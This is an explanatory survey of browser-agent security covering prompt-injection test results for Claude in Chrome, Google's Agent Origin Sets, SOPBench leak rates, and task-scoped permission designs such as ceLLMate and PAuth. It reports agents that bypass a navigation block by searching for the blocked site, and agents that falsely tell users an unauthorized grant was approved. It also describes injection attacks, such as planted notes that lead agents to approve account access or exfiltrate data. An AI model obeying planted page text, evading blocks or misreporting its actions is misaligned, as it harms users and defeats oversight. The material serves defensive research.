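Anthropic's *Claude in Chrome is generally available* (August 2026) reports the results of testing these safeguards with prompt injection, for example an email with hidden text telling Claude to forward the user's other messages to an attacker.

Besides the classifier, Anthropic tested probes, which scan a page or email for likely attacks as Claude receives it. When a probe detects one, Claude gets a warning to treat the content with suspicion.

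No attack in the test Anthropic developed for the product's pilot succeeded against Claude Fable 5, Opus 5 or Sonnet 5, even without probes or the classifier. Anthropic replaced that test with stronger attacks from professional red-teamers, who attack systems to find their weaknesses.

| Model and safeguards | Attacks that succeeded |
| --- | --- |
| Opus 4.5, no added safeguards | 17.6% |
| Opus 4.5, with the probes available in November 2025 | 16.7% |
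| Opus 5, no added safeguards | 3.8% |
| Opus 5, with current probes and the classifier | 0% |
| Sonnet 5 and Mythos 5, with current probes and the classifier | 0% |
| Fable 5, with current probes and the classifier | 0.3% |

The figures without safeguards exclude attempts in which Claude never opened the page or message containing the attack. Anthropic checked the successful attacks against Fable 5 by hand and found that all were in low-severity scenarios.

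Changes to the model itself made a large difference. Without added protections, the rate of successful attacks fell from 17.6% for Opus 4.5 to 3.8% for Opus 5. By contrast, the 2025 probes had stopped only about one in twenty of the attacks that would have succeeded against Opus 4.5. The current probes and classifier together stopped all the attacks that would otherwise have succeeded against Opus 5, but the published figures don't separate their effects.

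A score of zero depends heavily on the attacks in the test. The attack success rate against Opus 5 rose from 0% to 3.8% when Anthropic switched to stronger attacks, and attackers outside the company will keep developing new methods. Anthropic calls prompt injection "a moving target". Its safety page lists an attack success rate below 0.08%, but that figure comes from a different internal test and isn't comparable with the 0.3% for Fable 5.

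None of these figures measures how much the site permissions help. To find out, Anthropic would have to run the same attacks with and without an approved list of sites. That comparison would be useful now that automatic approval can skip the per-site check.

### Agent Origin Sets in Chrome

Google's agent, auto browse, is a feature of Gemini in Chrome that carries out tasks on the web. In *Architecting Security for Agentic Capabilities in Chrome*, Parker (2025) explains that an agent with unrestricted access to a user's logged-in sites could bypass the separation between origins. To prevent this, Google uses Agent Origin Sets, which limit the agent to origins related to its current task.

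The design has two sets for each session. The agent may read pages from read-only origins. On read-writable origins it may also click and type. For the recipe task, the sets might look like this:

| Origin | Set | What the agent can do |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The cooking site | Read-only | Read the ingredients |
| The supermarket | Read-writable | Read pages, search and fill the cart |
| An advertiser's frame on the cooking site | Neither | Nothing, because Chrome doesn't send the frame's content to the model |
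| The user's webmail | Neither | Nothing |

The agent can pass what it reads on the cooking site to the supermarket's site, but not to an origin outside the read-writable set. If a comment on the recipe contains a hidden instruction to copy the user's email to another website, the agent should be unable to open the email or write to that website.

The planning model, which reads pages and chooses the next step, proposes origins for these sets, so the user doesn't have to list them. A separate gating function then decides which origins are relevant to the task. Google shields the gating function from web content, so a malicious page can't give it instructions directly. The planning model can also use pages the user has explicitly shared with it, but it still needs the gating function's approval to add an origin.

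The sets can grow as the agent works. If the supermarket has run out of saffron, for example, the planning model might select a spice shop instead. Before Chrome adds the shop's origin and opens the page, another model checks whether the shop is relevant to the task. The same check applies before a page can redirect the tab to a new origin.

Chrome also checks the full web address when the model has written it, because an address can carry information. A request for `https://attacker.example/?code=4921` sends the code to the server even if the page doesn't exist. Chrome therefore uses a fixed rule to restrict the model to known, public addresses.

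### Checks on actions and sensitive sites

An agent with access to the right origin can still take an inappropriate action there, so before Chrome carries out an action, a second model, the User Alignment Critic, checks whether it serves the user's goal. The Critic should approve if the planning model proposes adding saffron to the cart, but reject a change to the account's delivery address and send feedback so the planning model can try something else. After repeated failures, the agent can hand control back to the user.

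The Critic receives only metadata about the proposed action, not unfiltered page content. Parker acknowledges that this gives it less context, but argues that its job is simpler than the planning model's because it only has to approve or reject. Anthropic's automatic check, by contrast, has access to the latest screenshot. This may help it identify what a button does, but may also expose it to text that an attacker has put on the page.

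Chrome checks the agent's destination against a list of sensitive sites, such as banks and sites with medical information, and requires the user's confirmation before the agent visits one. It also requires confirmation before the agent signs in with a password from Google Password Manager, and the model never gets direct access to the stored password. Before making a purchase or sending a message, the agent "will try to pause" and either get permission or ask the user to complete the step.

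Parker's wording is more cautious for purchases than for sensitive sites, probably because purchases are harder to detect. Chrome can check a bank's address against a list, but to detect a purchase, the system has to recognize that a particular button will place an order. Parker says Google is still working on edge cases.

### What Chrome has released so far

Parker wrote in December 2025 that the first release tracked only the design's read-writable set, because Google wanted to see how the limits affected real tasks before tuning them. That version could restrict where the agent clicked and typed, but it lacked the design's separate list of origins the agent could read.

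Tests from January and February 2026 are consistent with this. Roesner and Kohlbrenner found that when they asked Gemini in Chrome about a page, it read frames from other origins. A full read-only set should prevent that unless the frame is relevant to the task.

Google doesn't appear to have announced that the read-only set is now in use. *Future Mode Part 2* (Berschadski, 2026) restated the design for business customers in August. It said that Chrome limits the agent to origins "strictly relevant to the immediate task", but did not mention the two sets. It also said that Chrome's history now marks pages the agent visited in the background, which aids oversight.

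Chromium's source code (Chromium, 2025) includes a file that delays navigations in tabs under the agent's control so that the browser can apply safety policies. The code that carries out the agent's actions has a function for adding writable origins and a step that waits for a yes or no before the agent moves to a different origin.

Google can configure that step with several switches, according to comments in Chromium. One turns on confirmation for new origins. Chrome normally gets the answer from a server, but a second switch makes it prompt the user instead. A third puts the check in a "dark launch" mode, in which Chrome queries the server but only logs the response. This would let Google measure how often the check would interrupt people before letting it block anything.

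In one copy of Chromium's code, confirmation for sensitive sites was on by default and confirmation for new origins was off. Browser makers often change such switches remotely for some or all users, so these defaults may not match what people have today. They suggest Google was still testing how strict to be about new origins when it wrote this code.

### OpenAI's approvals for one turn

OpenAI's *Manage browser and computer use in your Enterprise workspace* describes site controls for Codex, an agent that can use websites through a browser in its desktop app or a Chrome extension. Administrators can allow or block sites by default and add exceptions for particular origins. If several rules match a site, blocking rules take precedence.

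Administrators can set separate rules for each origin on opening the site, uploading files, downloading files and using the DevTools Protocol. They can also turn off full DevTools access everywhere. Chrome's own site settings have no controls this specific for an extension with the `debugger` permission.

In OpenAI's Codex, an ordinary approval can last for one turn, meaning Codex's work in response to a single message, or for the whole thread. If someone asks Codex to fill a supermarket cart and approves the site for one turn, the approval ends when Codex finishes, and a later message asking it to add milk would need a new one. This is closer to task-scoped access than `activeTab`, which depends on where the tab goes rather than when the task ends.

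Users may also be able to save an "Always allow" approval for a site, or for a capability such as downloads across all sites. Administrators decide whether to permit this, and their restrictions override a user's approval. An automated reviewer can handle some requests in place of the user, as in Claude in Chrome.

### Who enforces each limit

In all these products, one part of the system may decide whether an action is acceptable while another carries out the decision. The table lists the main limits of the two designs described above.

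| Limit | Who decides | What enforces it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Chrome's "on click" setting | The user | The browser, but almost certainly not for `debugger` |
| Claude's per-site check | The user | The extension's code |
| Claude's automatic approval | A model | Anthropic's software |
| Claude's ban on purchases | Anthropic | Probably Claude's training and the classifier |
| Chrome's confirmation for sensitive sites | Google's list, then the user | The browser |
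| Chrome's check on new origins | A model that doesn't see web content | The browser |
| Chrome's pause before a purchase | Fixed rules and models, then the user | The browser, if the system recognizes the purchase |

The per-site check in Claude in Chrome can still work when a prompt injection has fooled Claude, because the text on a page doesn't change the extension's code. But attackers who hijacked the extension, as others did Cyberhaven's, could publish an update that removes the site check, the prompts and the classifier. The update would need no new Chrome permission, because the extension already has `debugger`.

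A limit built into the browser would still work under that attack. Google could require an extension to have access to a site before attaching the debugger to it, as Devlin first proposed in 2014. Users could then restrict an agent extension to chosen sites, and Chrome would enforce the restriction. The change would break extensions that declare `debugger` without host permissions, but Google accepted much larger disruption when it retired Manifest V2.

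Chrome enforces its agent's limits in the browser, so a fooled planning model can't simply bypass them. The model can still propose a harmful origin and make it look relevant. Roesner and Kohlbrenner noted that Google hadn't explained how it determines relevance or how well that decision withstands malicious input. The gating function doesn't read web pages, but it receives proposals from a model that does, and Google hasn't published how often the function wrongly approves an origin.

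## What site permissions do not stop an agent from doing

An agent that opens only sites its user has approved can still copy private information from one of those sites to another. It can also do something on an approved site that the user never wanted, such as giving a stranger's program access to an account.

### Carrying data between sites

The same-origin policy restricts scripts but does not stop a person from copying and pasting between tabs. A browser agent can move information in a similar way. Text it reads on one site stays in its context, and it can type that text into a form on another. The browser does not block this because no script crosses the boundary between the sites.

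Roesner and Kohlbrenner demonstrated a complete attack of this kind on ChatGPT Atlas, OpenAI's agentic browser. A malicious page embedded a page from another site and used the agent to steal its contents. Chrome with Gemini, Claude in Chrome and Perplexity's Comet met the conditions for the same attack, though an attacker would still need a successful prompt injection. The researchers concluded that the same-origin policy in such browsers is only as strong as the agent's defences against prompt injection.

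The attack works only if the sensitive site lets other sites display it in a frame and its cookies still work there. But a malicious advertisement in a frame can also use the attack to steal from the page around it.

In the University of Washington's account of the study, Roesner says some agents mixed information from different origins, probably while compressing their memory. An agent that resists a malicious instruction on a page might still follow it later, once its memory no longer records where the instruction came from.

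### How often agents leaked data in SOPBench

SOPBench, a benchmark released in June 2026, measures how often agents carry private data to the wrong site. Each test has a source page with private information, such as a bank account or a pharmacy record, and a destination page where the agent might disclose it, such as a Reddit thread or an online form. The benchmark covers ten categories of source and five of destination. Most of the pages are synthetic, with invented personal data.

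In the main test, the agent does an ordinary task on the source page and then another on the destination page, where an attacker has planted text meant to make the agent reveal what it read on the source page. The benchmark counts a violation only when the agent writes exactly the data the attacker wanted, so partial leaks don't count.

The tests covered six models across five agentic browsers. Three browsers were open source (VisualWebArena, SeeAct and BrowserOS) and two were commercial (Comet and Atlas). The open-source browsers ran each combination of source and destination 100 times. The commercial ones ran each only three times because someone had to operate them by hand. The totals for Atlas and Comet below are sums of the published results.

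| Browser and model | Test | Attacker's text | Runs with a leak |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| BrowserOS, GPT-5.4 | Private data to a Reddit page | Written by hand | 3–42%, depending on the source |
| BrowserOS, GPT-5.4 | Private data to a Reddit page | Refined automatically | 31–73%, depending on the source |
| Atlas, GPT-5.5 | All 50 combinations | Written by hand | 99 of 150 |
| Comet, Claude Sonnet 4.6 | All 50 combinations | Written by hand | 92 of 150 |
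| BrowserOS, three models | Source page embedded in the destination page | None | 100% |

Leak rates depended heavily on the destination. With the same browser, model and handwritten attacks, the rate for Google Forms ranged from 81% to 100%, perhaps because forms routinely ask for personal details. The leaks don't seem to be limited to synthetic pages. On saved copies of real pages, BrowserOS leaked data in 40% to 100% of runs, depending on the model and the pair of sites.

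In the last row of the table, no attacker had planted any text. The user asked the agent to write something like a summary of the whole page in a text box on that page, and the agent included private data from the embedded site. Arguably the agent followed the user's instructions, but a user may not realize that part of a page comes from another site. When the two sites were on separate pages and nobody had planted any text, the developers observed no violations.

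Anthropic's own tests suggest that newer models resist prompt injection much better than these. But if an attack does succeed, a list of approved sites won't stop the leak when both sites are on it.

### What SOPGuard's confirmations cost

Trail of Bits' *Lack of isolation in agentic browsers resurfaces old vulnerabilities* (2026) had already recommended extending the same-origin policy to AI agents. SOPBench's developers built SOPGuard, a defence that does this, and added it to BrowserOS.

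When the agent reads a page, SOPGuard records the text with the page's origin. Before the agent writes text to a page, SOPGuard compares the origins of the text's sources with that page's origin. If any differ, it pauses and asks the user to approve or deny the action.

Text is hard to trace once the agent has reworked it. If an agent reads prices at three shops and writes down the average, that number may not appear on any of their pages. SOPGuard prompts the agent's own model to identify which earlier pages it drew on. Labeling the text with the origin of every page visited so far would be simpler, but it would cause many false warnings. GPT-5.4 and OpenAI o3 identified the origins well, with average scores of at least 0.955, where 1 is a perfect match.

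SOPGuard cut the violation rate to zero in the benchmark's attack tests and in the test with embedded pages. It made tasks take 2.07–5.79% longer and caused no statistically detectable loss in the agent's performance.

SOPBench doesn't count a transfer as a violation if the user approves it, so the zero shows that SOPGuard prompted the user before each leak, not that people would have refused. People who see many confirmations tend to stop reading them, as Roesner, Kohno and colleagues argued about permission prompts in 2012.

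The tracing step may also be a weakness, because the model that reports where text came from may have read the attacker's instructions. The developers tried attacks aimed at this step, and even the stronger kind raised the violation rate only slightly. They accept that better attacks may be possible.

Zverev, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *SPIDES*, tested SOPGuard independently on MicroNet, a set of 28 linked websites they built for the purpose. One harmless task was to check a discount on a deals site against the regular price on a shopping search engine. The agent had to carry the product's name from one site to the other, and SOPGuard prompted for approval in all 25 runs, 33 times in total.

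An agent that buys the ingredients for a recipe transfers data between origins each time it reads an ingredient on the cooking site and types it into the supermarket's search box. SOPGuard checks each write separately, so a recipe with twelve ingredients could produce twelve confirmation requests, all for what the user asked the agent to do.

Across all the tasks in MicroNet, SOPGuard requested an average of 0.22 approvals per completed task. However, 22 of the 56 tasks required data to cross between sites. If SOPGuard had requested approval at least once in each of those, the average should have been closer to 0.4. It probably let some transfers through without requesting approval, perhaps because it checks text that the agent types but not information that moves in other ways.

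### Private data and strangers' text on one site

SOPGuard does not prompt the user when data stays within an origin, but moving data this way can be just as harmful as sending it to another origin. In one of Zverev and colleagues' tests, a malicious message on a social network led the agent to copy the user's private recovery email address into their public profile. The disclosure succeeded in all 25 runs, with no prompt from SOPGuard.

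Zverev and colleagues argue from cases like these that restoring the same-origin policy is not sufficient, because one site can hold both private messages and public profiles, and not necessary, because many legitimate tasks need data to move between sites. Depending on the model, 53.2–73.2% of their full set of attacks got past SOPGuard. For most of the attacks, once the planted text reached the model, the researchers replaced the model's choice with the attacker's. The test therefore measures what a defence stops after the model has been fooled, not how often real attacks would work.

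Pages from a permitted origin can also contain third-party content. In *What It Is, Not What It Says*, Iqbal (2026) recorded which scripts created or changed each element on 1,270 real web pages. Browsers attributed 58.7% of third-party elements to the site itself, because a third party's script can write directly into the main page. Chrome's agent is designed to ignore frames from unrelated origins, but Iqbal points out that this content passes the check because it isn't in a frame and carries the site's own origin.

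A supermarket's own server delivers its shoppers' reviews, but strangers wrote them. *Prismata* (Villa and Tan, 2026) therefore sets limits for each element of a page instead of each site. Depending on the element, a click on the same page might also complete a purchase, post a reply or open an advertisement.

SPIDES, Zverev and colleagues' own defence, also works at this level. Site operators mark which parts of a page are private and which contain untrusted text. The software hides those parts from the agent until it needs them and restricts what the agent can do after reading them. SPIDES blocked every attack in the test, but made 1.84 approval requests per completed task, about eight times as many as SOPGuard.

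It also needs websites to add the labels and keep them accurate. Zverev and colleagues compare this to the accessibility information that many sites already provide. Iqbal notes that sites have been slow to adopt even established security measures, and derives the labels from the page automatically instead. Iqbal's view is probably more realistic for the ordinary sites an agent will visit in the near future.

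### Hardy's confused deputy

A misled agent can do more on a permitted site than leak data. The general problem is older than the web. Hardy's *The Confused Deputy* describes an incident at Tymshare, a company that rented out time on shared computers.

Tymshare's users ran a compiler that could write debugging output to a file they named. The compiler also kept statistics in a protected directory, so the operating system gave it permission to write there. The company's billing records were in the same directory. One user named the billing file as the place for debugging output, and the compiler overwrote the records.

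The user had no right to change the billing file. The compiler had that right, but for a different purpose. The compiler was a "confused deputy" because it used authority from one party on a file that another party had chosen, and it had no way to tell which authority it was using.

Adding more checks didn't solve the problem neatly. The compiler couldn't block all writes to the protected directory, because some might be legitimate, and a list of sensitive files would go out of date. Tymshare added a way for programs to state which of two authorities they were using, but soon found that some programs needed more than two.

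Hardy's preferred solution was a capability system. A user who wanted debugging output would have to give the compiler a capability for the output file, and no ordinary user would have a capability for the billing records.

Clicking an `activeTab` extension at least identifies the tab it should use. Approving a site for an agent lets it act there with the user's authority, but doesn't specify which buttons, accounts or addresses it should use. The agent chooses those as it works, partly based on the text of the pages it reads. If an attacker wrote some of that text, the attacker can end up choosing which of them the agent uses while logged in as the user.

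### Approving access the user never asked for

Hossen (2026), in *The Agent Clicks Approve*, measured how often this happens when the action gives someone lasting access to an account. The agents used browser-use, an open-source framework, with either Claude Haiku 4.5 or GPT-5.5. Hossen ran two scenarios:

- The user asked for a summary of a page. A planted note on the page presented an outside program's access request as something that had to be cleared first. The approval screen was on another origin.
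- The user asked the agent to complete any pending setup tasks in a guide. A planted note supplied an address for a webhook, a setting that makes a service send information automatically to an outside address, in this case the account's billing events.

The agent could open only the scenario's sites, so in effect it already had a list of approved sites. The unauthorized action still succeeded in all 73 attack runs without a defence. It was an approval in 53 of those runs and a webhook in the other 20.

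With a harmless note in place of the planted one, the agent sent no requests in any of the 92 runs. In 72 of those runs, Hossen had also removed the link to the approval screen, so the agent had little chance to go wrong. The other 20 are better evidence, because the guide still linked to the settings page and the agent registered nothing.

Hossen then added a written policy to Claude Haiku 4.5's instructions, under which only the user's task could authorize a grant and text on web pages was untrusted. Seven of ten approval attacks still succeeded. With the same policy, only one of ten succeeded on another version of the pages, which labelled the untrusted text and used standard permission vocabulary. Ten runs on each version is a small sample, but the difference suggests that a written rule may work mainly when the page looks like the situation the rule describes.

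This matters for products that rely on a model to recognize sensitive actions. Anthropic says Claude in Chrome asks before granting an authorization, even on sites the user always allows. Hossen didn't test that product, and this rule might well have stopped these attacks. But if the rule depends on Claude recognizing an authorization, Claude could be more likely to miss one that a page describes in unfamiliar terms.

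### Checking the request against the task

Hossen's other defence puts the check in the service that receives the agent's request, without changing the agent. Before the agent starts, the service receives an "authority envelope", a list of the exact grants the user's task allows. An entry for an approval names the outside program and the account, and an entry for a webhook gives the full address. The service rejects any request that doesn't match an entry.

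A task that asks only for a summary has an empty envelope, so the service rejects every grant. The envelope is fixed before the agent reads the page, so a note planted there can't change it, even if the note changes what the agent requests.

| Condition | Runs in which the action went through |
| --- | --- |
| Attack, no defence | 73 of 73 |
| Approval attack, written policy (Claude Haiku 4.5) | 7 of 10 |
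| Attack, check at the service | 0 of 70 |
| User's task named the action, check at the service | 73 of 73 |

The agents were just as misled with the check in place. They sent the unauthorized request in all 70 runs, and some tried again after a rejection, for a total of 103 requests.

The envelope has to be specific. In one test, the user's task named an archive account, but the page requested access to the main account. Claude Haiku 4.5 submitted an approval for the main account in all five runs, and the service rejected each one. An envelope that named only the outside program would have allowed those approvals. GPT-5.5 noticed the mismatch and submitted nothing in eight runs.

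After the service rejected the approval, the agent used its final answer to tell the user to approve the access request in 49 of 53 runs, usually in the attacker's own words. In two more, it wrongly reported that the access had been approved. A user who trusted the answer might then complete the attack by approving the request themselves, and the service would have no reason to stop them. Hossen concludes that the service's decision should reach the user directly, not through the agent.

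*Compromise Is Not Consequence* (Hagverdiyev, 2026) provides further evidence for checking requests at the service. Hagverdiyev recorded the request a model made after reading an attacker's text, then sent the same request under different credentials. With a broad credential, between 8.9% and 37.8% of the requests led to a harmful action, depending on the model. With credentials limited to the task, none did, and the service never blocked a permitted request. Because the requests were identical, differences in the model's behavior can't explain the result.

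Both experiments tested easier conditions than real use. Hagverdiyev used five small models and wrote each task's permitted actions by hand. Hossen used two models, a test server with no login step, and one planted note for each scenario. The result of 73 out of 73 isn't a general rate, because other models and less direct notes produced lower attack rates on a different version of the pages.

The envelopes also came from a simple program that recognized only two forms of request. Producing an envelope from whatever a user types is a separate problem, and a mistake would either block something the user wanted or allow something they didn't. Hossen's check is also strict about vague tasks. If someone asks an agent to finish the setup steps in a guide, the service rejects even a legitimate webhook until the user repeats the request and includes the webhook's address.

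Services would also need to cooperate. Each would have to know that an agent was controlling the session, and receive the envelope through a channel that web pages can't influence. A company could arrange this for its own applications, but it's harder to see how an agent's maker would get every supermarket and webmail provider to do it soon.

### What a site grant does limit

A list of approved sites still limits which origins a misled agent can reach, as long as the agent can't get around it. *ceLLMate* (2025), a proposal for confining browser agents, describes a powerful attack in which a malicious site sends the agent to an unrelated site where the user is logged in and has it do something harmful there, such as deleting email. If the user approved only a cooking site and a supermarket, a malicious comment on a recipe can't make the agent open the user's webmail.

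The protection weakens quickly as the list of approved sites grows. Two approved sites give data two possible routes, one in each direction, while five give it 20, because data can move from each site to the other four.

Making some sites read-only, as Google's Agent Origin Sets are designed to do, removes many of these routes. If the agent can read five sites but write on only one of them, four routes remain. The agent can also still misuse anything the user's account allows on the site where it can write.

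A grant like the one in Hossen's test can also outlast the task. On a real service, an outside program that the agent had approved could read the account without going through the agent or the browser. Removing the site from the agent's list wouldn't end that access. The user would have to revoke the grant in the service's own settings.

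## Deriving an agent's access from its task

A misled agent would have less to misuse if its access covered only what the current task needed and ended with the task. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) advises developers to scope permissions to the current task instead of to a persistent agent identity. *Who Grants the Agent Power?* (2025), which covers agents that operate phones, argues for permissions "as transient and specific as the tasks themselves". Among browser permissions, `activeTab` is the closest existing model for task-based access.

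### activeTab and a task grant, part by part

| Part | `activeTab` | Task grant |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Trigger | A click or another user gesture | A request in words |
| Scope | The origin open in one tab | The sites, and perhaps the actions, that the task needs |
| Lifetime | Until the tab moves to another origin or closes | Until the task ends or a time limit passes |
| Revocation | The browser deletes the extension's permissions for the tab | The browser or the website refuses further requests |
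| Enforcer | The browser | The browser, the website or both |

In both cases, access follows something the user deliberately asked for, and it expires. *Beyond OAuth* (Sharma, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) compares the text of a task to the user gesture in Roesner and colleagues' system-owned buttons. Pressing a camera button authorizes one photo, and telling an agent to transfer $100 to Bob could similarly authorize that one transfer.

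The comparison also fails when a task spans several sites. Chrome can grant `activeTab` access without a list of sites because a tab has only one origin at a time, but someone has to write such a list for the task.

An agent may also run when nobody is there to click. *Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems* (Pirch, Horlboge et al., 2026) describes agents that wait for incoming messages, scheduled times or signals from other services. Someone who schedules a task for every Monday could approve its access once, and the browser could switch the access on only during each run, but the approval would be permanent. If an incoming email starts the task, a stranger can choose when the access begins by sending one.

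Chrome can detect when a tab closes but can't directly observe when a task is finished. The agent can report that it has finished, but a misled agent might not do so.

The hardest difference to handle is that a click identifies one tab exactly, while a request in words needs interpretation. "Sort out the Fernhill invoice" could mean checking it, correcting it or paying it. *Overeager Coding Agents* (2026) points out that users rarely list which actions are off-limits, so the agent has to infer this from context.

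### Reconciling an invoice

Suppose a user tells an agent, "Compare invoice 1042 in my email with the bill in our accounts, and correct the bill's amount if they differ." The email is at `https://mail.example` and the accounts are at `https://books.example`. The agent reads the invoice, opens the bill and finds a different amount. It returns to the mail site to check for a later version of the invoice, then goes back to the accounting site to correct the bill.

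The user could give the agent access in four ways:

```
All sites    any action on any site, until the user removes access
Per site     any action on mail.example and books.example,
             until the user removes access
activeTab    any action on the tab's current origin,
             until the tab leaves that origin or closes
Task grant   mail.example:  read messages about invoice 1042
             books.example: read bill 1042, change its amount once
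             until the task ends, or for 30 minutes at most
```

The table shows how many times the user has to answer a prompt or click, assuming no earlier approvals. It also shows the total for a year if the user gives the agent a similar task every month.

| Grant | Prompts or clicks, first run | Prompts or clicks, 12 runs | Origins reachable during the task | Origins reachable afterwards |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
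| All sites | 1, at installation | 1 | Every site | Every site |
| Per site | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| `activeTab`, one tab | 4 | 48 | 1 at a time | 1, until the tab moves or closes |
| `activeTab`, two tabs | 2 | 24 | 2 | 2, until the tabs move or close |
| Task grant | 1 | 12 | 2 | None |

If `activeTab` is applied literally in one tab, the user has to click so often that they might as well do the task themselves. Opening the sites in separate tabs halves the clicks, but access continues for as long as the tabs stay open.

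The task grant leaves no access behind, though it requires a confirmation every month. The browser could skip the confirmation and treat the request as approval, but then nobody would check whether the software had chosen the right access.

Suppose the invoice email contains hidden instructions for the agent to change the supplier's bank account in the accounting system. Every grant except the last allows this, because each lets the agent do anything on the accounting site. The last grant blocks it by limiting the agent to one change on one bill. A task grant that listed only the two origins would still allow it.

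Even that limit doesn't help if the invoice is forged. The user asked the agent to make the bill match the invoice, so an attacker who sends a convincing invoice for a larger amount can get the agent to enter that amount without breaking any rule.

### How ceLLMate selects and enforces a grant

To enforce a rule about changing one bill, software has to recognize the action that changes it. This is difficult to do from clicks, because clicking the same point on the screen can do different things on different pages. Blocking particular commands is also unreliable. *ceLLMate* describes an agent that was blocked from navigating directly to Hacker News, so it searched for the site on DuckDuckGo and clicked the result.

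Their system instead checks the requests the browser sends to websites. On the software-development site GitLab, for example, a `POST` request to a particular address adds a login key to the user's account, whichever button the agent clicked. Each website supplies an "agent sitemap" that matches requests like this to named actions. The website's developers or a trusted third party then write policies for those actions, such as allowing the agent to view a shopping cart or place an order up to a set price.

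When a user submits a task, the system works in four steps:

1. A model reads the user's request and predicts which sites the task needs.
2. For each site, the model reads the request and the available policies, and selects the smallest set that is enough for the task.
3. The user sees the selected policies in a dialog box and can change them.
4. The software checks every request from the agent's browser session and blocks those that the policies don't allow.

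The developers tested three models from 2025: Claude Opus 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5.1. The models identified the right sites in 93–100% of tasks, depending on the model and the number of sites. They selected exactly the right policies in 94–100% of tasks for shopping, travel and software-development sites. They did less well when a shopping policy also needed a detail such as a maximum price, getting 81–97% of those tasks fully correct.

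One error involved a request to add a sofa costing less than $300 to a wishlist. The model chose a policy for adding items to the shopping cart, apparently because that policy had a price limit.

The policy tests covered one site at a time. If a model is right 95% of the time for each site and its errors are independent, it will get both sites right in about 90% of tasks like the invoice example.

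Enforcement was more reliable than selection. The developers used scripts to imitate a completely hijacked agent on GitLab, and the system blocked all 12 attacks, including attempts to delete projects and steal access tokens. Each attack needed an action that the selected policies didn't allow, so the test doesn't cover misuse of permitted actions.

The checks made a series of page loads take 7.25% longer with 100 sitemap entries and 15% longer with 300. People would hardly notice the delay, because an agent spends most of its time waiting for its model.

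The larger share of the work falls to websites. The developers wrote GitLab's sitemap by hand, covering 51 functions, and someone would have to update it when the site changed. In the invoice example, the accounting company would have to publish a sitemap that distinguishes changing a bill's amount from changing a supplier's bank account.

### Predicting permissions from a task's wording

In *Empirical Evaluation of Task-Based Permission Scoping Architecture for AI Agents*, Noyan (2026) tested a simpler approach for agents in companies. The data were 600 invented workplace tasks, each labelled with the permissions it needed from a list of 15, such as reading a database or sending external email. Noyan trained a small language model on 500 of them to predict the permissions from a task's wording, and tested it on the other 100.

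Noyan gave each permission a risk weight from 1 to 3 and measured how much weighted exposure each method removed, compared with giving every task all 15 permissions. Limits based on the employee's department removed 27.9%. Adding the classifier raised this to 84.4%.

That figure also counts permissions that the system wrongly took away, so a classifier that denied everything would score 100%. The share of tasks in which the classifier denied at least one needed permission is more informative. It was 21%, or 23% when the classifier was combined with the department limits. Before the experiment, Noyan had required this share to be below 10% for practical use, and had also set a minimum for precision.

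Each denial makes the task fail or gives the user another prompt. At the combined rate, someone who gave an agent 20 tasks a day would run into nearly five denials.

Noyan tried stricter and looser settings and tested Claude Haiku 4.5, a larger general-purpose model. In the table, unneeded access is the total risk weight of the permissions a task received but didn't need, averaged across tasks. All 15 permissions have a total weight of 31.

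| Model and setting | Tasks denied a needed permission | Unneeded access per task |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Trained classifier, strictest | 27% | 0.42 |
| Trained classifier, recommended | 21% | 0.53 |
| Trained classifier, loosest | 16% | 0.97 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5, standard | 11% | 1.12 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5, loosest | 10% | 2.88 |

No setting met Noyan's criterion. Loosening Claude Haiku 4.5 from its standard setting to its loosest prevented denials in 1% of tasks but more than doubled the unneeded access.

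A better model might make fewer errors, but some errors come from the permissions themselves. A single permission covered reading any database, whether it held public figures or customer records, and it caused about a third of the classifier's weighted unneeded access. Noyan argues that splitting such permissions would help more than improving the classifier.

Other research also suggests that adjusting the threshold for granting permissions wouldn't solve the whole problem. *Trust Is Not a Score* (2026) describes a study in which frontier models left out permissions that a task needed and also granted sensitive ones that it didn't. Making such a model grant permissions more readily would reduce the omissions but increase the number of unneeded permissions.

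### Authorizing exact actions

A task grant can be even narrower with PAuth, a system by Sharma and colleagues that authorizes individual actions together with their details. In their example, the task is "pay a quarter of my Citi balance using my Chase account". Both banks receive the signed text of the task, and a model at each bank translates it into a short program. Chase's software uses this program to calculate the expected payment. Citi signs the balance it reports, so the agent can't alter it. If the balance is $1,200, Chase accepts a payment of $300 to Citi but asks the user about a payment of $301.

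PAuth completed all 100 test tasks without an extra prompt when their wording gave every necessary detail. With the original wording, it did so for 71. The other 29 left something out or referred to information elsewhere, such as in a file, so PAuth asked the user. It also stopped to ask about all 634 calls that deviated from the tasks, for example by changing the recipient of a payment.

These tests used software tools with defined functions, not ordinary web pages. PAuth also requires every participating service to run a model and read the whole request, so the accounting company in the invoice example would see what the user had asked about their email.

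Under PAuth, the accounting site would probably prompt the user to approve the change to the invoice too. The agent has to find the amount in the text of an email, and PAuth treats anything a model extracts from text as unpredictable, so the site couldn't confirm that the agent had the right amount.

### When no grant is the smallest

Some tasks have no single smallest sufficient grant of access, so "minimum access" doesn't always identify one set of permissions. In *Incomparable Minima in Agent Tool Authorization*, Xu (2026) looked for such tasks using the permission tables that Microsoft and Google publish for their online services. Between 29.8% and 33.3% of tasks on Microsoft Graph, which gives programs access to Microsoft's services, had no single smallest grant, compared with 3.2% of tasks for Google. Xu generated the tasks from the tables, so these percentages don't show how often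 real users would encounter the problem.

In one Google example, a program needs to read basic information about a data project. One permission that allows this covers 286 functions across 10 services, including some that change data. Another is read-only but covers 565 functions across 27 services. Neither includes everything the other covers, so the choice depends on whether the user worries more about unwanted changes or about how much the program can read.

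*ceLLMate* avoids this problem by requiring each site's policies to have an order from which the software can pick the least powerful sufficient option. Xu's results suggest that existing permission systems often won't have such an order. Xu recommends showing the alternatives to whoever approves the grant, which is reasonable for an administrator who sets up an agent once but would add another question for someone reconciling an invoice.

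### Choosing access before reading any pages

If a model chooses what access to grant, the user has to trust that choice. A critic could say that this only moves the problem, since the original danger was that a model could be fooled.

But the model can choose the agent's access before anyone has a chance to fool it. In *ceLLMate*, the selecting model reads only the user's request and the prepared policies, and the grant stays fixed once the user approves it. PAuth's translating model has no access to outside content either. Text hidden in an invoice arrives too late to change what the agent may do, as with the authority envelope in Hossen's experiments.

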